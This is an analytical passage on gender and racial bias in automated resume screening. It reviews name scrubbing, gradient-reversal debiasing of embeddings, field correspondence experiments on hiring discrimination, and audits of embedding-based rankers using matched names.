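De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) had already controlled for occupation in *Bias in Bios*, the paper that introduced the biographies. They sampled equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. After scrubbing, a classifier based on word counts identified gender with 65.5% accuracy and a neural network with 68.2%. Both are well below the Brussels figures, but the methods are also older, so occupation may not explain the whole difference.

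With names and pronouns removed, the words most useful for predicting gender included "husband", "mother" and "women". De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained a second network to predict occupation, and it gave more weight to "women" when names and pronouns were removed than when they were left in. They compare scrubbing to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a player's shoes can still reveal the player's gender.

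Resumes are longer than biographies and aren't written in the third person. The largest test on real resumes is an older study, *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), which used 709,000 resumes from applicants to eight US technology firms. Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man with a woman who had a similar degree, field, skills and length of experience, which left 348,000 resumes, and then removed progressively more of the text. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier correctly tells a random woman's resume from a random man's, where guessing gives 0.5.

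| Text removed | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, emails and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 |

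Switching to BigBird, a language model for long documents, raised the score from 0.75 to 0.82 on the same text, so a low score on a leakage test may only mean that the tester used a weak classifier. The scores in the last rows may also be too low, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after each removal, and a retrained classifier might have found other cues.

They also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms called back. Removing gendered words did not hurt its predictions until the gender score had fallen to about 0.7. Removing more made the predictions worse, and the model was useless by the time gender was nearly unrecoverable.

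None of these classifiers is an embedding ranker, but the closest used only the average of off-the-shelf word vectors. It scored 0.68 after names, gendered words and hobbies were removed, which shows that an embedding can lose much of the gender information in the text. A version of the same vectors that other researchers had "debiased" scored 0.67, barely an improvement.

The words that most strongly indicated a woman's resume included "ballet", "collaboratively", "grace" and "hopper", the last two presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. Those for men included "eagle", "scout", "forklift", "aggressively" and "married". Parasurama and Sedoc (2022), in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, point out that many of the words that predict gender aren't masculine or feminine in the usual sense. A vendor who deletes only the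 obviously gendered words will leave most of these other words in.

Some gendered wording may also describe the work accurately. In *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*, Yang, Njoto and colleagues (2022) collected about 1,800 resumes from US workers in 16 occupations and found that women used more verbs that suggest low power, such as "assist" and "serve". After they balanced the occupations and removed all names of people, places and organizations, their best classifiers still predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.66, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. But the women tended to have lower-ranking jobs within each occupation, and those jobs may involve more assisting.

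Wording is also linked to who gets called back. In *Gendered Language in Resumes*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used a matched sample of 330,000 resumes to measure how far each departed from the norms for its writer's gender. Women whose resumes looked more like men's were less likely to get a callback, but men whose resumes looked more like women's were not. This was an observational study of hiring by technology firms, not of rankings by an embedding model, and the women may have differed in other ways. If the wording itself caused this difference, deleting names might help these women, because software that has only the text would have trouble detecting a mismatch between the writer's gender and the wording.

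### Gradient reversal

If deleting words leaves too much gender information in a resume, a developer can try to remove it through training. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested one such method, adversarial debiasing, which trains part of a network to predict gender and the rest to make that prediction difficult.

Their system is a neural network that takes a biography's embedding and the structured fields and predicts a suitability score from 0 to 1, rather than ranking by cosine similarity. They trained it on scores that FairCVdb's creators had deliberately lowered for women to imitate biased hiring records, and kept the unbiased scores to check the results.

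The network's shared layers first turn each profile into a new vector. One output then predicts the suitability score from this vector, and another predicts gender. Training reduces the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}$$

where the first term is the error in the predicted scores, the second is the error in the predicted genders, and λ sets how much gender counts. Ordinary training would lower both errors and so make the shared vector more informative about gender. To prevent this, a gradient reversal layer sits between the shared vector and the gender output. It passes the vector forward unchanged, but when the corrections travel back through the network it flips their sign. The gender output still gets better at predicting gender, while the shared layers change in whatever way makes its job harder. In effect, the shared layers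 minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}$$

The original embeddings do not change, because the researchers computed them in advance. The developer of a plain cosine ranker would have to add trainable layers to use this remedy.

To see whether it worked, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys took the 100 test candidates with the highest unbiased scores. They then calculated what share of the men in this group, and what share of the women, also ranked in the network's top 100. The recall gap is the difference between the two shares, and the men's share was higher in every case.

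| Embedding model | Gender accuracy, scrubbed | Gap, original text | With reversal | Gap, scrubbed text | With reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.331 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| GloVe | 0.757 | 0.627 | 0.190 | 0.208 | 0.172 |
| BERT | 0.774 | 0.526 | 0.486 | 0.150 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa | 0.768 | 0.545 | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| MPNet | 0.770 | 0.545 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
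| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.754 | 0.486 | 0.271 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.749 | 0.526 | 0.308 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
| OpenAI large | 0.802 | 0.488 | 0.391 | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| OpenAI small | 0.766 | 0.527 | 0.351 | 0.089 | 0.252 |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the gap for all nine models, though only slightly for BERT. Scrubbing the text narrowed it more for every model except GloVe. On scrubbed text, adding reversal narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four. It widened mostly because more qualified men made the top 100, rather than because qualified women dropped out. With OpenAI's small model, for example, reversal added seven qualified men to the top 100 and removed one qualified woman.

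Small changes in this table mean little. The recall figures imply that the 100 best candidates were 49 men and 51 women, so one person changes recall for their gender by about two points. A single woman accounts for the apparent improvement for fastText on scrubbed text. The researchers also chose each network's settings by comparing its overall score distributions for men and women, which doesn't guarantee a small gap among the highest-ranked candidates. Reversal seems to help when the text contains obvious gender cues and to have no dependable effect once they are gone. *What's in a Name?* (2019) found something similar with a different debiasing method, which made only a small difference on the original biographies and a smaller one on scrubbed text.

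Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys do not report how well a new classifier could recover gender after gradient reversal, a method that can look more successful than it is. Elazar and Goldberg used it to hide writers' race in a model that judged the sentiment of tweets. During training, the built-in adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, which suggested that the model had hidden race completely. They then trained a new classifier with the same design on the finished vectors, and it reached 56%, or nearly 60% on tweets not used in the training. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports better protection than earlier methods across eight datasets, including biographies, so the technique has improved. A developer who uses it should still test the result with a new classifier.

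### Whether a ranking uses what a classifier can recover

Gender can be recoverable from an embedding without affecting the ranking. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and every man's resume has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and every woman's (0.8, −0.6). The sign of the second number reveals gender with 100% accuracy. If the job's vector is (1, 0), every resume has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, so gender makes no difference. If the job's vector is (0.96, 0.28), the men score 0.936 and the women 0.600. The leakage test gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't use the job's vector.

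Experiments on other systems also show that information can be recovered from a model's vectors even when it doesn't help with the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A classifier could still recover tense from one model's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on mixed tenses.

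In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) provide an example closer to hiring. Using FairCVdb, they trained scoring networks on BERT and RoBERTa embeddings of the original biographies, from which gender is almost perfectly recoverable. When they trained on unbiased scores, women made up 51% and 52% of the top 500. When they trained on scores that penalized women, the figures fell to 31% and 33%. Gender was equally recoverable from the embeddings in both cases, but only training on the biased scores rewarded the networks for using it. The comparison is more favorable than real hiring, because the unbiased scores depended on nothing in the biography except the sector. It also doesn't carry over to plain cosine rankers.

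Leakage also did not predict unfairness in the Brussels results. On scrubbed text, the embeddings that revealed gender most accurately tended to have slightly smaller recall gaps (a correlation of about −0.4 across the nine models). With so few models and such noisy gaps, this is not evidence that leakage is harmless. But an employer who picked fastText, the model with the lowest leakage, would have had one of the larger gaps.

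Even a tiny leak can matter if it lies in the direction of the job's vector. In another two-number example, men's and women's vectors overlap almost completely and all lie on the same side of the job's vector. Men's cosines average 0.806 and women's 0.800, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best possible classifier labels a resume "man" whenever the cosine is above 0.803, and it is right 54% of the time. A leakage test on 500 resumes would miss this more often than not. Yet the gap between the averages is a fifth of a standard deviation, the same as in the earlier example of shortlist cutoffs, where the women's impact ratio was 0.70 for the top 10%. If only the top 1% advances, the ratio falls to about 0.59.

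A better test is to remove the gender information and see what changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how researchers have done this with language models, with a control that removed the same number of directions at random. For a ranker, auditors would remove the directions in the resume vectors that predict gender, rank everyone again and count how many people enter or leave the shortlist. They would need the random control because removing anything from the vectors will change some people's ranks.

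### What blind screening achieves

Removing names, pronouns and titles is worth doing. It needs no special training, and in the Brussels study it cut the recall gap for every embedding model, from between 0.49 and 0.63 to between 0.09 and 0.21. But the results on scrubbed text were still unequal, and seven of the nine networks had an impact ratio below 0.8 in their top 100. These networks had learned from scores that penalized women, so a cosine ranker would not necessarily do the same. But a company that trains on biased hiring records can't rely on name removal to keep the bias out.

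Rewriting each resume into fixed fields, as ManpowerGroup's parser does, probably removes more gendered wording than deleting names does. The fields would still reflect differences between the jobs men and women hold, and an auditor would have to test the parser's output to find out how much other information about gender remains.

Name removal also makes name-swapping audits uninformative. If the software deletes names before embedding a resume, swapping "Emily" for "Greg" cannot change the score, so the system will pass any test based on names, even though words like "ballet" or "assist" would affect the score as much as before.

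In Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, Parasurama argues that employers can't blind an algorithm to gender and should monitor its outcomes instead. Monitoring outcomes would catch many of the problems that leakage tests can only suggest, but equal outcomes for men and women can hide unequal treatment among women. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* describes De-Arteaga's research on occupation classifiers already adjusted for fairness. Female surgeons who used the word "empowerment" in their biographies were still less likely to be recognized as surgeons. Such an adjustment mainly helps the women who write most like men, and an audit that only counts how many women get through would not detect this.

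## Matched resumes sent to employers

Association and leakage tests examine a model's vectors, so they can't show whether anyone loses an interview because of a name. Social scientists have measured that for decades by sending applications from invented people to real employers. Their results show how much a name matters when employers are filling real jobs. None of the experimenters discussed here set out to test an embedding ranker, but researchers who test embedding models have copied their method.

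### Why random names reveal cause

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, then compare the responses. The signal is usually a name, and the response is usually a callback, an employer's attempt to contact the applicant.

Hiring records alone can't separate discrimination from other causes. If a firm interviews fewer Black applicants than white ones, the reason may be race or something in the resumes that the firm saw and the researcher didn't. A correspondence study avoids this problem because the experimenter writes the resumes and assigns the names at random.

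For each application, let *Y*(W) be 1 if the employer would call back under a white-sounding name and 0 if not, and let *Y*(B) be the same for a Black-sounding name. The effect of the name is *Y*(W) − *Y*(B). Nobody can observe both, because an employer who received the same resume under two names would notice. Random assignment gets around this. The applications with white-sounding names are a random sample of all the applications, so their callback rate estimates what the rate would have been if every application had carried such a name. The same holds for the Black-sounding names, and therefore

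$$\bar{Y}_{\text{white}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{Black}}\;\approx\;\text{the average of } Y(W)-Y(B)$$

The approximation improves as the number of applications grows.

Randomly assigning names also removes the usual correlation between a name and the rest of the resume. Real applicants named Lakisha and Emily may differ in their colleges, neighborhoods and choice of verbs, but the invented ones don't, on average. A correspondence study that varies only names therefore measures disparate treatment and leaves out bias that works through proxies.

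### Two experiments, twenty years apart

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago, mostly by fax. They usually sent four resumes per ad, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one resume in each pair a Black-sounding name.

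Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about four times its standard error, and a white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience. The gap was 2.3 points for the weaker resumes and 4.1 for the stronger ones, because better credentials did little for applicants with Black-sounding names.

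For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to the same companies to find out which ones discriminate. They sent about 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large US firms, with up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. A job normally received eight applications in four pairs, each pair with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Employers tried to contact 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days.

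The gap averaged 2.1 points but varied widely between firms. A single firm's gap is hard to measure, because even with several hundred applications its standard error is typically nearly 2 points. Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the variation expected from chance from the variation they observed, which left a standard deviation of 1.9 points between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. The researchers flagged 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce about one false alarm among the 23.

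An audit based on the four-fifths rule would flag the 2004 results but not those from 2022. The 2004 callback rates give an impact ratio of 6.45 / 9.65, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold, while the 2022 rates give 0.92. The gaps in percentage points are fairly similar, but the later applicants were much more likely to be contacted, so the gap is a smaller fraction of their callback rate. Even a firm with a gap of 5 points, among the worst in the experiment, would have an impact ratio of 0.80 if it contacted 25% of white applicants. Yet treating applicants differently because of the race their names suggest is disparate treatment, whatever the impact ratio.

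Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gender gap varied more between firms than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some firms favored men and others women. Jobs with a lot of customer contact tended to favor women, and jobs requiring manual skills tended to favor men. In *Getting a Foot in the Door*, Park and Oh (2025) combined 37 US experiments with 243,202 applications and also found no significant gender gap on average, but important differences by type of occupation. An audit that pools all jobs could miss these differences.

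Race and gender also interact. In the 2022 experiment, a female name raised a white applicant's chance of contact by about 0.7 percentage points and lowered a Black applicant's by the same amount, so an analyst who looked only at gender would see no effect. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from zero by itself, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

### Whether discrimination has declined

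The smaller proportional gap in the newer experiment may not mean that discrimination has declined, because the two experiments covered different employers and jobs. Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, also provide little evidence of a decline. *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) analyzed 90 field experiments from six Western countries and found no decline in five of the countries. The experiments ran from 1969 to 2019 and involved 174,000 applications, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023). *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) identifies France as the exception and adds that discrimination rose in the Netherlands.

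The size of the gap is less certain than its persistence. Lippens reanalyzed 283 correspondence studies with about 1.4 million applications and found that many estimates shrank after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favor striking results. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) combined hiring experiments with similar ones on rental housing and found that the less precise studies reported larger racial gaps, which is what publication bias would produce. The 2022 experiment is less exposed to this problem because it was large and had a preregistered analysis plan.

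A flat trend is weak evidence about software, because many other things changed while employers moved from faxed resumes to online portals, and the newest experiment in Quillian and Lee's analysis predates most current embedding models.

### What else a name signals

Employers may infer more than race from a name. Kline and colleagues, citing Gaddis (2017) among others, write that parents' income and education vary between names within the same race and gender. If employers read "Latonya" as a sign of a poor family, the experiment measures a mixture of racial and class discrimination.

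Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to calculate, for each first name, the share of mothers who had finished high school. They then checked whether names with more educated mothers got more callbacks.

| Group of names | Lowest callback rate | Highest callback rate | Rank correlation of callbacks with mothers' education |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | Emily, 7.9% | Carrie and Kristen, 13.1% | −0.32 |
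| Black women | Aisha, 2.2% | Ebony, 9.6% | −0.38 |
| White men | Todd, 5.9% | Brad, 15.9% | −0.03 |
| Black men | Rasheed, 3.0% | Jermaine, 9.6% | −0.60 |

If class explained the gap, the correlations should be positive, and all four are negative. This is a reasonable reply, but the test is weak because each group has only nine names, so a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant. The two sets of names also barely overlap in class. On average, 92% of the mothers of children with the white women's names had finished high school, compared with 61% for the Black women's names.

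Kline and colleagues had more data, roughly 1,100 applications per first name. They found no significant differences among first names of the same race and sex. Strong class effects should have produced such differences, so race probably accounts for most of the gap. However, they could have missed effects of a point or so.

The table also shows how much results can depend on the choice of names. Four of the nine Black women's names got more callbacks than Emily, so an experimenter who compared only Emily with Ebony would have found a gap in favor of the Black applicant. Much of this variation is noise, because each woman's name appeared on about 200 resumes and each man's on about 70, which gives standard errors of roughly 2 and 3 points. Using many names reduces the effect of chance, and Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender. But their names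 weren't representative, because they kept only first names that belong to one race more than 90% of the time. Many Black Americans have names that don't indicate their race, and these experiments don't measure how employers treat them. For an embedding model, it also matters how often each name appears in the training text.

### Entry-level jobs, first callbacks and invented people

Both experiments measure only employers' first responses, because the researchers could not follow invented applicants to an offer or a salary. Bias at the interview stage might widen the gap or narrow it. The range of jobs is also limited. The 2022 experiment covers only entry-level positions at firms whose websites the researchers could use, while the 2004 experiment included some management jobs and found a similar racial gap there. Neither covers people who find work through friends or through a staffing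 agency that searches its own database, as ManpowerGroup does.

The method also depends on deceiving employers, who would probably behave differently if they knew about the test. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to avoid detection. At the contact rates they report, employers tried to reach about 20,000 people who did not exist. This took up the time of recruiters who had not agreed to take part, and some real applicants may have waited longer for a call. The burden on each employer is small, though. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that firms typically received hundreds of resumes per ad, so four more would hardly have added to the work. An outsider also probably could not get equally strong evidence openly.

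### Which stage produced the gap

A callback comes at the end of a process that may include screening questions, a ranking model and a recruiter, and the experimenter sees only the result. Three invented firms show the difficulty:

| Firm | White applicants shortlisted | Black applicants shortlisted | Shortlisted white applicants called | Shortlisted Black applicants called | White callback rate | Black callback rate |
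|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Biased recruiters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Opposite biases | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The first two firms look identical from outside, although one should fix its software and the other its recruiting practices. The third firm's ranking is as biased as the first's, but a correspondence study would not detect the bias. Deleting names before ranking wouldn't resolve this either, because a recruiter may still see the name on the original resume.

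Kline and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of software from that of people. Outside companies ran the application systems of 83 of the 108 firms, so they checked whether the racial gap varied with the platform. The gap varied only slightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between platforms. They report that platforms explain 0.1% of the variation between firms and conclude that platforms aren't an important cause of it. That percentage appears to have a misplaced decimal point, because the figures in their tables give (0.59 / 1.85)², or about 10%.

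Ten percent is a modest share, but it isn't an estimate of how much bias the software causes. Firms choose their platforms, so a difference between platforms may reflect their customers. Two firms on the same platform may also use different features, and whether a model ranked the applicants can't be determined from the platform's name. If every platform disadvantaged Black applicants equally, the effect would appear in the average gap and not in the differences between platforms. The researchers also made sure that every invented applicant passed any personality test or other assessment, which removed one possible source of bias.

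Another result suggests that human decisions contribute to racial gaps in callbacks. The gaps were much smaller at firms that called applicants from fewer phone numbers, perhaps because central hiring departments follow rules while local managers use their own judgment. This is only a correlation, and firms with central departments may also use their software differently.

### Running the same experiment on a model

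A researcher who has the ranking model can avoid several of these problems. The model can score the same resume under both names without the first score affecting the second, so the researcher observes the equivalents of both *Y*(W) and *Y*(B). The researcher doesn't need to create two different but equivalent resumes, average over many applications to learn how a name affects one of them, or deceive a recruiter.

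Bertrand and Mullainathan needed almost a year to send 4,870 resumes. A researcher auditing an embedding model can put 100 names on each of 500 resumes and compare the 50,000 resulting embeddings with 1,000 job descriptions. A computer can calculate those 50 million cosine similarities quickly. The researcher can also run the parser, the embedding model and the reranker separately to see where a difference first appears. But the resumes, names and jobs are still samples, so even an exact result for these 500 resumes may not hold for others.

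A researcher who scores resumes directly does not observe the hiring process. Whether a lower score keeps an applicant from getting an interview depends on the other applicants, the employer's filters and how far down the list a recruiter reads, and researchers outside a company usually have to invent these conditions. Researchers who send matched resumes to employers can instead measure callbacks, which applicants want and which come from employers with jobs to fill.

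An employer could combine the two methods by submitting invented applications to its own live system and recording each one's rank and the recruiter's response. It could then tell whether an application got no callback because of its rank or because of the recruiter's decision.

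## Matched resumes put through embedding models

Wilson and Caliskan adapted the correspondence study to test embedding models. They put different names on the same resumes, scored every copy against job descriptions, and counted which names appeared on the copies that reached the top 10%. This is the most direct published evidence of name bias in rankings by cosine similarity. Its best-known figure, that the models favored white names in 85.1% of tests, is easy to misread. The preference reversed when the researchers used a different set of white names.

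### Eighty names on every resume

The resumes and job descriptions came from two public datasets. Wilson and Caliskan sorted both into occupations and kept the nine with at least 20 of each, which left 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions. Secondary school teachers had the fewest resumes (20) and accountants the most (133).

The study took 120 first names from a database that rates how strongly each name suggests a race. The main experiment used 80 of them, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and a second experiment used the other 40, which were all white names. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans hold in roughly equal numbers. Each resume in the main experiment appeared under all 80 names, so the 20 teachers' resumes became 1,600 copies, and the top 10% for a teaching job was 160 copies.

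The three models are based on Mistral-7B, an open language model. E5-mistral-7b-instruct and GritLM-7B are separate adaptations of it, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further-trained version of E5. The models take a short instruction along with the job description, and the researchers averaged scores over ten wordings of the instruction so that no single wording decided the outcome.

A chi-square test then checked whether the selected copies split evenly between groups. For example, the 160 copies might include 95 with white names and 65 with Black names, when an even split would be 80 of each. The test squares each difference from 80, divides by 80 and adds the results: 225/80 + 225/80 = 5.6. If the copies were independent draws, chance would produce a total above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this split counts as a significant preference for white names. Each comparison had 27 tests, one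 for each combination of three models and nine occupations.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names vs. Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's names vs. women's names | 14 tests (51.9%) | 3 (11.1%) | 10 |
| White men vs. Black men | 27 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| White women vs. Black women | 13 (48.1%) | 7 (25.9%) | 7 |
| Black women vs. Black men | 18 (66.7%) | 4 (14.8%) | 5 |
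| White women vs. white men | 7 (25.9%) | 5 (18.5%) | 15 |

The first row has no counts because 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, which is not a whole number of tests. The figures for white and Black names would fit 69 and 7 tests out of 81. Perhaps the race results combine three different cutoffs, but Wilson and Caliskan don't say so.

The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it does not show what share of the selected resumes had white names, or how often a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant. A test can be significant with a split of 70 to 30 or, with enough resume copies, 51 to 49, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from the share of significant tests.

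### Race and gender together

The race result comes mainly from the men's names. White men's names were ahead of Black men's in every test, while white women's names were ahead of Black women's in only about half. An auditor who compared applicants by race alone would miss this difference.

The gender results are harder to interpret. Men's names led in 14 tests overall, yet women's names led more often within each race. White men led white women in only five tests, and Black men led Black women in only four. Each of the four groups had 20 names, so apart from small effects of moving the cutoff, men can lead overall only if their lead in one race outweighs any deficit in the other. These counts could occur only in an unlikely pattern, so the overall preference for men's names is less certain than the preference for white men over Black men.

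The preferences also did not follow occupational stereotypes, although the association tests had given reason to expect that models would favor women for nursing and men for engineering. Only GritLM favored women's names, in three tests, one of them for engineers, the occupation with the lowest share of women among the nine (15.4%). Only E5 favored Black names, for teachers and miscellaneous managers. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as a general default. Two models built on the same base can favor different groups for the same job, so an audit of one is weak evidence about the other.

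### Common names and rare names

In the main experiment, the researchers aimed for white names about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in Dolma, a public text collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, which is roughly the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. They chose the second set of white names to be about as common as the Black men's names. With those names, the result reversed. Black names were ahead in 14 of 27 tests, white names in six, and neither in seven.

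A good argument for the first set is that employers see applicants' real names. If a ranker penalizes rare names, matching the names on frequency would remove a real cause of harm to Black applicants from the test.

The argument for matching names by frequency is that frequency is a confounder, so without matching, nobody can tell whether the model responds to race or to rarity. The two problems harm different people and need different remedies. A penalty on rare names would also hurt a white applicant with an unusual name and many immigrants. Realistic names are the better test for an employer worried about disparate impact, while matched names are better, at least in principle, for a developer looking for the cause.

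Neither set quite does its job, though. The published name lists give these median counts in Dolma:

| Group | Main experiment | Matched experiment |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10.1 million | 1.8 million |
| White women | 10.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Black men | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Black women | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |

White women's names were thus about 20 times as common as Black women's in the main experiment, not 5.5 times, and almost four times as common in the supposedly matched one. A simple penalty on rare names is unlikely, because Black women had the rarest names but were favored over Black men in 18 of 27 tests. In the matched experiment, Black names were still rarer overall but were favored more often than white names.

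The counts are only a rough guide to how familiar a name is, because they include every use of the word. The count for "May" includes the month, and the counts for "Virginia" and "Kenya" include the places. Full names can differ widely in frequency, with "John Williams" occurring 643,330 times in Dolma and "Mohammad Williams" three times.

Matching on frequency may also have introduced a new signal. Many rare white names are rare because they have gone out of fashion, and the matched list includes Ethel, Mildred, Wilbert and Earnest. A model could associate these names with older people. The list of Black men's names includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may suggest a religion or a country of origin as much as a race. The reversal therefore shows that replacing one list of white names with another can change which race appears to be at a disadvantage, but it doesn't prove that frequency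 caused the original result.

### Resumes cut down to a job title

Wilson and Caliskan also repeated the experiment with resumes that contained only a name and a job title. White names led in 17 tests and Black names in nine, with no significant difference in one. Removing nearly everything else should have strengthened the preference for white names if the models simply preferred those names, but it did not. Men's names still led in 14 tests, but the number in which women's names led rose from three to nine.

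Names had more influence in shorter texts, but that influence was no more consistent. The effect of a name seems to depend on the words around it, so results for full resumes, which averaged 1,154 tokens before truncation, may not apply to systems that embed a short summary.

### How large the name effect is

The natural comparison for a name effect is the average score gap of 0.0437 between resumes from the right and the wrong occupation. A name effect close to that size would be serious, while one of 0.001 would matter only between resumes with nearly equal scores. Wilson and Caliskan mark where the groups' average scores differ significantly but don't report the size of the differences, so their results don't show how serious the name effects are.

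The effect appears to be small. Resumes with white men's names appeared in the top 10% more often than those with Black men's names for all nine occupations, but their average scores were significantly higher in only four. A slight shift in scores can be hard to detect among the much larger differences between resumes and still affect who makes the cutoff.

For the teaching jobs, for example, if names had no effect, the top 160 copies would be the 80 copies of the best resume and the 80 copies of the second best. With a small name effect, some copies of the third resume overtake some copies of the second. Nearly all of the measured bias then comes from one or two resumes near the cutoff, while the copies of the best resume make the top 160 under any name. In a real applicant pool, too, a small name effect would mostly harm people near the cutoff. That harm matters because these are the people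 whose outcome the ranking decides.

### Whether copies count as independent evidence

A chi-square test assumes that the selected copies are independent, but they are not, because each resume appears 80 times and each name appears on every resume. Yadav found a similar error in an embedding audit, where pooling dependent pairs made a trivial difference look overwhelming.

The large number of selections makes the tests very sensitive. The count of 27 tests implies that each test combines all the jobs in an occupation. For teachers, 52 jobs with 160 selected copies each make 8,320 selections, so a split of 51.1% to 48.9% would be significant. For miscellaneous managers, there are about 82,000 selections, so a split of 50.4% to 49.6% would be significant. These splits correspond to impact ratios of about 0.96 and 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold.

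Reusing names is the bigger problem. If each name slightly raises or lowers scores for reasons unrelated to race, such as its spelling, 20 white names and 20 Black names will have somewhat different average scores by chance. That difference will recur across resumes, jobs and occupations because the names are always the same. The 27 results favoring white men over Black men all come from one comparison of 20 names with 20 others, in three related models, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 independent experiments would be.

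A permutation test like the one in WEAT, with the race labels shuffled among the names, would address this. Wilson and Caliskan have published their code and data, so others could run it. The results for white and Black men are consistent, so the gap between them would probably survive the test, but it is hard to guess whether the smaller gaps would.

### Four commercial models

The closest thing to a replication is Seshadri, Chen and colleagues' *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025). They tested two embedding models from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral on 525 resumes written by a language model and 1,175 from the public dataset that Wilson and Caliskan had used. They used 154 LinkedIn job postings and 100 names for each of the four groups, again with the surname Williams.

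All four models selected the groups unevenly for some jobs, but they didn't all favor the same group. In the top 10% ranked by Cohere's model, white women were the largest group for 48% of the jobs with generated resumes and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group for 73% and white women for 5%. A company that changed its embedding supplier could therefore reverse its gender bias without noticing.

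Seshadri and colleagues found a significantly uneven top group in only 3.66% of jobs when they tested each job separately, but the figure rose to 30.68% when they combined the jobs in each occupation. They attribute the increase mostly to the larger samples, which make the same unevenness easier to detect.

The lower figure is below the roughly 5% of jobs that a well-behaved test at the usual 5% level would flag even if names had no effect. This is probably because copies of the same resume tend to enter or miss the top group together, which keeps the name groups more equal than independent draws would. Matched copies can therefore make a chi-square test flag too few differences for a single job, though it can flag too many when many jobs are combined, because names are reused.

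Seshadri and colleagues measured exclusion, the share of top-ranked resumes that drop out of the top group when the name changes. They added a control that the earlier experiment lacked by also swapping names within the same race and gender. Replacing one white woman's name with another's excluded about as many resumes as changing the race or gender. Changes of race or gender excluded an average of 46% of resumes from the top five. In Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces excluded 73%.

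Some of this exclusion is unavoidable, because a resume in the top five of several hundred is there partly by luck, including the luck of having a name that happens to suit the job description. Almost any change is more likely to lower its rank than to raise it. A high exclusion rate is therefore evidence of an unstable ranking, but it is evidence of bias against one group only if the rate depends on the direction of the name change. It did for Mistral's model, where 63% of the top five dropped out when a man's name was changed to a woman's, compared with 28% for the opposite change.

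*What is in a name?* (2025) also suggests that much of a model's response to a name has little to do with the group the name signals. It compared versions of book texts that differed only in the characters' names, which were all Indian. Across 12 embedding models, the average similarity between versions ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, where identical texts would score 1. Book texts repeat names far more than resumes do, so the effect on a resume should be smaller.

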